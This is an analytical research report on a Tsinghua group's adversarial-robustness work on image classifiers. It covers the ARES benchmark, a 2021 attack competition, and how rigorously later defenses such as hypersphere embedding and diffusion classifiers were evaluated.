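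The only randomized defense in the CIFAR-10 part was random self-ensemble, which injects noise into the network and averages the predictions. It kept 23.5% accuracy under BIM with averaged gradients, but 79.7% under NES, a query-based attack. Dong and colleagues conclude that randomized defenses are more robust to query-based attacks because random answers make the estimated gradients unreliable. NATTACK lowered the defense's accuracy to 48.6%, so part of its robustness to NES came from the weakness of that attack.

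The group also knew about the problem with oblivious attacks. The appendix of its December preprint repeats Nicholas Carlini's criticisms of DeepSec, an earlier evaluation platform, including that it tested defenses on adversarial examples made against undefended networks. The group's own mixup inference paper, posted three months earlier, had relied partly on such a test.

### From RealSafe to ARES

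The group wrote its own software because none of the public libraries it examined had as many as ten of the benchmark's 15 attacks, and none drew both curves. The group called the software RealSafe in the conference paper and later renamed it ARES, for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. The first ARES release, mirrored on OpenI's *ARES* page, ran on TensorFlow and came with eight ready-made networks for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The current version, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, runs on PyTorch, adds attacks on object detectors and includes tools for adversarial training. The group still asks users to cite the CVPR paper. The repository dates from March 2020, and the last change recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *ARES 2.0* listing was in October 2023.

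### The competition and its rules

In 2021 the group used ARES to run a public contest with Alibaba's security team, alongside a CVPR workshop. Su's announcement, *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (2021), also lists the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as an organizer. The contest offered prizes in two tracks, one for attacks on ImageNet networks without the usual limit on pixel changes and one for white-box attacks on defended networks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) reports on the first track.

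Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, describe the white-box track, which drew more than 1,600 teams. Teams submitted code, and their score was the percentage of images that the defended networks misclassified, averaged over all networks. The limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. There were three stages:

1. All teams attacked 15 networks whose identities they knew, on 1,000 images per dataset.
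2. The best 100 teams attacked 15 secret networks.
3. The best 20 teams attacked the same secret networks on 10,000 images per dataset.

The secret networks made it difficult to tune an attack to one defense, and the organizers asked for "general" attacks. Each attack could use at most 100 gradient computations and 200 predictions per image on average. By comparison, the PGD attack that cut ADP's accuracy to 7% in the 2020 study could take up to 750 gradient steps on an image that was hard to attack.

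The contest therefore measured how efficiently a standard attack can work, rather than how far a patient attacker can get against a particular defense. This was reasonable because the organizers used only adversarially trained networks, which have usable gradients and no randomness. That choice also ruled out mixup inference and the ADP ensemble trained on clean images. By this report's count, ten of the 30 networks came from the Tsinghua group's papers, including one adversarially trained MMC network in the first stage. Dong and colleagues don't give scores for individual networks, so the contest adds no evidence about that defense beyond AutoAttack's result.

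### The winning attacks

| Team | Final score | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| green hand | 51.104 | 17 restarts with shrinking steps, skipping images that look hopeless |
| UM-SIAT | 50.961 | A loss that doesn't saturate, with a different plan for weaker networks |
| S3L | 50.955 | A quick test at a larger limit to find images not worth attacking |
| BorderLine | 50.895 | Starting points based on the logits of real images |
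| Kanra | 50.888 | Many very short restarts, then a longer attack from the best ones |
| BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | More iterations for the harder images |

The scores are nearly identical, and the winning score of 51.1 means that the networks kept about 49% accuracy on average. Most of the top teams saved computation on images that were easy or hopeless to attack and spent it on the rest. S3L estimated that attacks succeed quickly on about half of the images and almost never on about 40%, so the remaining 10% decide the ranking. To find the hopeless images, S3L first attacked each image for five steps at twice the permitted limit. If that failed, the team gave up on the image, which it reports was a mistake in only about one case in 10,000.

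The attack's starting point also made a large difference. BorderLine's plain PGD scored 46.18 in the first stage. The team raised this to 51.76 with output diversified initialization, an existing method that picks a random direction for the logits and takes a few gradient steps that way before the main attack. Targeting different wrong classes, adding momentum and using real images to choose the direction together added only 0.64 more. If both versions used the same number of gradients, poor starting points alone inflated these networks' measured accuracy by more than 5 points.

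UM-SIAT's method is the most relevant to the MMC loss. The team found that cross-entropy saturated on many of the networks, to the point where the numbers underflowed, so it divided the logits $z$ by the gap between the true class and its strongest rival:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i},\; y\right).$$

For an MMC network with scores of 0 for the true class and −222 for the others, the scaled scores are 0 and −1. Each wrong class then gets a probability of about 8.5%, whereas ordinary softmax rounds it to zero.

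The team also ran a short untargeted attack followed by targeted ones. If accuracy dropped sharply in the targeted phase, the team classed the network as weak and divided the remaining iterations among all nine wrong classes. The adversarially trained MMC network would likely be classed as weak, since AutoAttack's targeted attack had lowered such a network's accuracy far more than its cross-entropy attack had.

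*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes another attack that its developers entered in the contest. On five strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced accuracy by 0.06 to 0.10 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, using about a sixth as many gradient computations. Efficient general attacks can evidently match AutoAttack on such networks, but the result is weak evidence about unusual defenses, against which standard attacks performed worst in the 2020 study.

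Dong and colleagues cite that study in the competition report. They list ensemble learning among the proposed kinds of defense, with the ADP paper as an example, and write that stronger or adaptive attacks soon showed most such defenses to be ineffective. They don't explicitly say that ADP was one of the ineffective ones. After the contest, the group set up a public leaderboard with the top five attacks, where others can submit attacks and defenses.

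### ARES-Bench on ImageNet

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, extended the leaderboard to 55 ImageNet networks. They again used robustness curves and gave a case where single figures had misled researchers. One earlier benchmark had found Transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and another had found no difference. Liu and colleagues attributed the conflict to the benchmarks' different perturbation limits.

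In their own tests, adversarial training worked much better on Transformers, and the best architecture kept more than 60% accuracy at 4/255. Adversarial training made the networks less accurate on most of the datasets with natural changes, such as new viewpoints or drawing styles, so robustness to attacks and to ordinary variation need separate tests.

Liu and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues when describing an arms race in which new attacks keep defeating defenses. Their review of earlier defenses calls adversarial training "arguably the most effective technique" and doesn't mention ADP, mixup inference or the MMC loss.

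## The Tsinghua group's defenses after 2020

Between 2020 and 2023, past and present members of the Tsinghua group published four papers that try to improve adversarial training. A fifth paper does not use adversarial training and reports the highest robust accuracy of the five. The dates and citations only partly support the idea that the 2020 study turned the group towards adversarial training.

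### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, changed a network's final layer and left the rest of adversarial training in place. In an ordinary network, the logit of class $l$ is the inner product of the image's features $z$ and the class's weights $W_l$, usually plus a constant. The inner product depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them:

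$$W_l \cdot z = \|W_l\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_l .$$

Hypersphere embedding scales both vectors to length one, so only the cosine remains. Unlike the MMC loss, it lets training choose the directions of the class vectors. The training loss also subtracts a margin $m$ from the true class's cosine and multiplies all the cosines by a scale $s$:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{l \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_l}}, \qquad s = 15,\; m = 0.2 .$$

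Face recognition researchers had already used such layers. Pang and colleagues argue that these layers suit adversarial training because they make the training attack more efficient. On an ordinary network, part of each attack step changes the length of the feature vector, which can't change the predicted class if the final layer has no bias term. (The untargeted attack on the MMC networks could waste its steps in the same way.) Pang and colleagues tested their argument by attacking a conventionally trained network with two steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 50.4% with the ordinary objective and to 33.8% when the attack normalized the features.

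They then added the layer to ordinary adversarial training, to adversarial logit pairing and to TRADES. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. The feature attack targets the network's internal features, and the adaptive attack is PGD on the training loss above.

| Training | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB | Adaptive PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 | not needed |
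| The same with hypersphere embedding | 57.6 | 52.9 | 54.5 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 50.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 | not needed |
| The same with hypersphere embedding | 51.8 | 48.6 | 51.9 | not reported |
| TRADES | 54.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 | not needed |
| The same with hypersphere embedding | 60.8 | 58.1 | 53.5 | not reported |

The new layer seems to add 6 points to adversarial training under ordinary PGD, but the gain is 0.9 points under the group's own adaptive attack.

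The difference probably comes from the scale. Ordinary PGD used cross-entropy on the unscaled cosines, which all lie between −1 and 1, so softmax spreads the probability widely. Suppose the true class has a cosine of 0.7, the closest wrong class 0.5 and the other eight classes −0.15. The closest wrong class then gets a probability of about 16%, and the other eight together get about 65%. The attack weights each wrong class by its probability, so most of the weight goes to classes that it has little chance of reaching. Multiplying the cosines by 15 puts nearly all of the weight on the closest wrong class. Dividing an MMC network's scores by a large constant creates the same problem.

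An ablation in the paper fits this explanation. The logits have a fixed range only when both the features and the weights are normalized. Under 20 steps of ordinary PGD, normalizing just one left accuracy within half a point of plain adversarial training (54.0%), while normalizing both raised it to 59.0%.

Under the most damaging attack on each network, hypersphere embedding adds 1.3 points to adversarial training, adds nothing to TRADES, and lowers logit pairing by about a point. The TRADES and logit pairing figures could fall further, because Pang and colleagues report the adaptive attack only for the combination with ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet they report a gain of 8.5 points for a 50-layer network (from 31.4% to 39.9%), also under ordinary PGD. That gain is probably overstated too, because with 1,000 classes, unscaled cosines spread the attack's gradient over even more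 classes.

Pang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. Their best network kept 53.74% accuracy, which they describe as the highest among networks trained without additional data, and a narrower one kept 53.16%. The group's next paper reports 53.26% and 52.19% for plain adversarial training on the same two architectures. The training recipes differed, but the comparison again suggests a gain of half a point to a point. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) keeps the layer and adds two loss terms based on the angles, on the grounds that existing forms of adversarial training did not use the angles.

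### How much the training settings matter

In October 2020 the group published *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which compares the code of tens of adversarial training methods instead of proposing a new defense. The group found that the methods used different values for settings that most papers hardly discuss, such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The table shows how changing only the weight decay affects a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

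| Weight decay | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |

Clean accuracy barely changes, so someone tuning a network on ordinary images would not notice the problem. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 5.8 points, about the largest gain ADP had shown when combined with adversarial training. Published differences between defenses could therefore come from training settings as much as from the defenses themselves. Retraining TRADES with the largest weight decay was enough to raise its accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.9% to 54.6% at a limit of 0.031, above the previous leaders on the AutoAttack benchmark.

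The survey lists one of the group's own 2020 defenses with a weight decay of 0.0001, the worst of the three values. This is most likely the adversarially trained MMC network, because the hypersphere embedding network used a different batch size and learning rate. If so, the training settings as well as the loss may have affected its 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. That makes the comparison with the network of Mądry and colleagues harder to interpret, but it doesn't support the claim that the MMC loss improves adversarial training.

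The paper also shows why the group began reporting AutoAttack next to PGD. One popular trick uses fewer attack steps early in training and more later. On an 18-layer network, it raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5%. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 points under ten-step PGD but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack, so the short PGD attack alone would have understated the loss in robustness.

The most direct response to the 2020 study in the group's papers of this period is in the discussion of label smoothing. Pang and colleagues recall their finding from the ADP paper that smoothing the ensemble's prediction reduces transfer between its members. They then write that label smoothing with standard training (on clean images) does not stop adaptive attacks, citing Tramèr and colleagues. They don't say that this applies to ADP, but ADP's entropy term is close to label smoothing and had produced most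 of ADP's reported gain.

In the same paper, they find that adding smoothing to adversarial training gains 0.5 to 1 point under strong attacks, and that too much smoothing reduces the gain. They also warn that smoothing can mask gradients and recommend that anyone who uses it follow the checklist of Carlini and colleagues. Their literature review lists ADP among the methods that improve on adversarial training, which is generous because ADP's main results came from ensembles trained on clean images.

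### Letting the network decline to answer

The ADP paper had tested its diversity detector, which was meant to reject adversarial examples, only against attackers who didn't know about it. When the group returned to rejection in May 2021, its tests included attacks on the detector.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues wrote *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) with researchers at Microsoft Research Asia. The usual way to decide whether to trust a prediction is to look at its confidence $c$, the probability of the predicted class. They point out that the probability of the *true* class would be a far better guide. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained 18-layer network classified 53.6% of the images correctly. Rejecting the images with the lowest confidence, with a threshold that rejects at most 5% of the correct predictions, raised accuracy on the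 remaining images to 57.2%. Rejecting by the true class's probability under the same 5% limit raised it to 88.8%.

Nobody knows the true class at prediction time, so the group trained a small extra network $A$ to estimate it. The rejection score is the rectified confidence

$$R(x) = c(x) \cdot A(x), \qquad A(x) \in [0,1],$$

and training pushes $R$ towards the true class's probability. The ideal value of $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and smaller for a wrong one. The module shares most of its layers with the classifier, so it adds little computation, and both train together on adversarial examples.

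The theory shows that the two scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. Let $\xi$, a number between 0 and 1, measure how far $A$ is from its ideal value, and keep only predictions with a confidence above $1/(2-\xi)$. For a correct prediction, $A$ is then at least $(2-\xi)/2$, so

$$R > \frac{1}{2-\xi}\cdot\frac{2-\xi}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A similar calculation shows that $R$ is below one half for every wrong prediction that passes the confidence threshold. The threshold is 0.53 for $\xi = 0.1$ and 0.67 for $\xi = 0.5$.

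The guarantee holds only at points where $A$ is accurate, and an attacker chooses the point. The robustness condition for mixup inference had the same weakness. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that making $A$ accurate for every permitted perturbation amounts to training a certified classifier, meaning one with mathematically proven robustness. They also say that only about half of the adversarial images they examined met the theorem's conditions.

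In practice the module improved accuracy only slightly. At 8/255 under 100 steps of PGD with ten restarts, rejecting by rectified confidence gave 58.2% accuracy and rejecting by plain confidence gave 57.3%. With TRADES the figures were 58.5% and 57.6%. Under ten-step PGD the trained module reached 58.4%, only about one point more than plain confidence, while rejecting by the true class's probability would have added 31 points.

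The paper also reports 84.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after rejection, up from 48.6% before. This isn't a breakthrough, because AutoAttack tries only to change the predicted class and returns the unaltered image wherever it fails. The detector therefore had to separate clean images from altered ones that weren't designed to evade it. Based on the two percentages, it must have rejected about five in six of the wrong answers.

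The adaptive attacks give a fairer picture. The group designed five objectives that try to fool the classifier and the detector at once, including a multi-targeted one that aims at each wrong class in turn, and ran each for 500 steps with ten restarts. Under the multi-targeted objective, networks that reject by plain confidence kept about 52%. The new module stayed ahead under all five objectives, Pang and colleagues report, but its lead was small to begin with. Using several objectives, one of them multi-targeted, is much closer to what Tramèr and colleagues recommend than the single-target attack on the MMC network was.

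### More training images from diffusion models

The MMC loss was partly a response to a shortage of training images. By 2023, researchers could address that shortage more directly by generating new images.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Other researchers had already used such images for adversarial training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the older diffusion model with a newer one that makes more realistic images in about 20 steps. Their defense changes only the data used for adversarial training.

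Their networks kept 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.58 points more than the previous best on RobustBench. On CIFAR-100 they kept 42.67%, a gain of 8.03 points. The networks used no external dataset but beat earlier ones that did. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation had kept 59.5%. The 70.69% was the leading figure in February 2023, and the remaining Tsinghua researchers still treated it as the record for adversarial training in a paper they presented in 2024.

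In that paper's re-test on 512 test images, one of these networks kept 70.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the claim held up. The network did much worse under changes it hadn't trained on. StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of altering their colors, reduced its accuracy to 2.9%.

Pang and Chao Du, who co-wrote the ADP and MMC papers, share an affiliation with Min Lin and Shuicheng Yan on the 2023 paper, which Jun Zhu did not co-write. Pang's 2021 paper on rejection still listed him at Tsinghua, so he probably left between May 2021 and February 2023.

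Later work has continued to use diffusion models in adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), from researchers in Taiwan, uses them for more than generating images. It trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports that this consistently improves adversarial training across settings and datasets.

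### A diffusion model as the classifier

The clearest exception to the trend came from Tsinghua. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) built a defense that uses no adversarial training. Dong and Zhu, who had both worked on the MMC loss, were coauthors, but Pang was not. The defense, a robust diffusion classifier, reached 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost 5 points above the best adversarially trained network.

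The method uses a diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class. Given an image $x$, the system adds random noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$ to get $x_t$, and the model predicts the noise on the assumption that the image belongs to class $y$. If the assumption is right, the prediction should be more accurate. The system averages the squared error over up to 1,000 noise levels and turns the averages into probabilities:

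$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,k)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]\big)} .$$

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest weighted error. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer of the diffusion model to predict the noise for all classes at once, which avoids a separate pass for each class.

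On its own, this classifier kept 35.9% accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore added likelihood maximization before it, which changes the image in five steps to make it more probable under the diffusion model. No pixel may change by more than 8/255. The attacker has the same limit, so likelihood maximization could in principle undo the attack completely. The table shows percent accuracy on the 512 images.

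| Defense | Clean | 8/255 per pixel | Euclidean limit 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on generated images | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| Likelihood maximization, then a conventional classifier | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Both (robust diffusion classifier) | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

Chen and colleagues support the idea with a theoretical result that an optimal diffusion classifier keeps 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. But they define the optimal model as the one with the smallest error on both the training and test images. Such a model has in effect memorized the test set and labels an image according to which stored images are closest. A change of 8/255 moves an image only a short distance, so an altered test image will nearly always remain closest to its original. The result is therefore weak evidence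 of robustness on images the model hasn't seen.

About 40 of the 75.7 points depend on likelihood maximization, so the headline figure is reliable only if the attack handles that part of the defense well. Computing the exact gradient of likelihood maximization takes second derivatives and a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues instead used the approximation from the ME-Net paper, computing the gradient as if likelihood maximization returned its input unchanged. They had enough memory to check this against exact gradients only for a version with one optimization step, where exact gradients left 69.5% accuracy and the approximation left 69.9%. This check doesn't show how good the approximation is for the five-step version that produced the headline figure.

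Each optimization step uses a single noise level, drawn at random. Chen and colleagues report that this made the defense much more robust than using all the levels at every step, and they attribute the improvement to the extra randomness. Gains of this kind have often disappeared once an attacker averaged over many draws. However, Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier's gradients from different draws had a cosine similarity of about 98%, so averaging would help an attacker little.

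They also designed an attack for the likelihood step. It looks for adversarial examples that already have high likelihood under the diffusion model, so that the step changes them little. This attack was weaker than the general-purpose approximation, leaving accuracy at 77.5%. An attack built for a specific defense should be stronger than a generic one, and when it isn't, the attack usually needs more work.

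The StAdv attack left the diffusion classifier's accuracy at 93.55%, the same as on clean images, although per-pixel changes lowered it by 58 points. A classifier that vulnerable to one kind of small change is unlikely to be completely immune to another, so the StAdv attack was probably failing.

None of this shows that the claim is wrong. Chen and colleagues did much more testing than the group had done for mixup inference, which also changes only the prediction step. They used their own gradients in AutoAttack, and they re-attacked a rival defense, as Tramèr and colleagues had done to the group's defenses. The rival, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it before classifying the image. With exact gradients, ten draws per step and larger steps, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy from the published 71.3% to 44.5%.

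No outside re-test appears to have lowered the 75.67%. The computation required may be one reason. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a competing diffusion defense, estimates that the robust diffusion classifier takes several hundred times as much computation per prediction, because it needs a model pass for every noise level in addition to the optimization steps. The heavy computation is also why the evaluation covers 512 images instead of 10,000. This leaves a standard error of about 2 points on each accuracy, so the 4.8-point lead over adversarial training is likely but not certain. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports competitive accuracy from a far smaller model on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and uses averaged gradients in its attacks.

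Related defenses have done badly in later tests. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines diffusion models that clean an image before a classifier sees it. When the random draws were the same during the attack and the test, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. An ordinary white-box attacker has less information, since a defense that draws fresh noise for each prediction can keep the draw secret. The test measures robustness for any one draw, which separates the diffusion model's contribution from that of unpredictability. Likelihood maximization also cleans the image with random steps, and the same test would show how much of the 75.67% depends on chance.

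Chen and colleagues mention their follow-up paper, which analyzes the certified robustness of the diffusion classifier. Testing against known attacks leaves open how far a stronger attack could lower accuracy. A certificate would partly answer this by giving a lower bound on accuracy that no future attack can break.

### Did the study cause the change?

Several details suggest that the group's later work was not simply a response to the 2020 study, although the order of events fits one. The group had already combined all three defenses with adversarial training before Tramèr and colleagues re-tested them. It posted the hypersphere embedding paper in February 2020, the same month as the study, though it may have known the results a little earlier because Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers before publication. The final version of the hypersphere paper cites work from October 2020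 but not the study. It cites Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner for the point that adaptive attacks defeat most defenses.

The later papers do cite it. Besides the remark on label smoothing, Pang and colleagues cite it in 2021 for the claim that adaptive attacks can evade most defenses, and Chen and colleagues cite it against defenses that clean the input. None of these citations names ADP, mixup inference or the MMC loss as a failed defense. The rejection paper credits the 2019 checklist of Carlini and colleagues for the design of its adaptive attacks. The MMC and mixup inference papers had also cited that checklist.

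AutoAttack appeared within weeks of the study and could also explain the better evaluations. Once a public leaderboard used it, defenders could hardly leave it out. The group used it in all five papers, including the hypersphere paper, which doesn't mention the study. The papers give no way to separate AutoAttack's effect from the study's.
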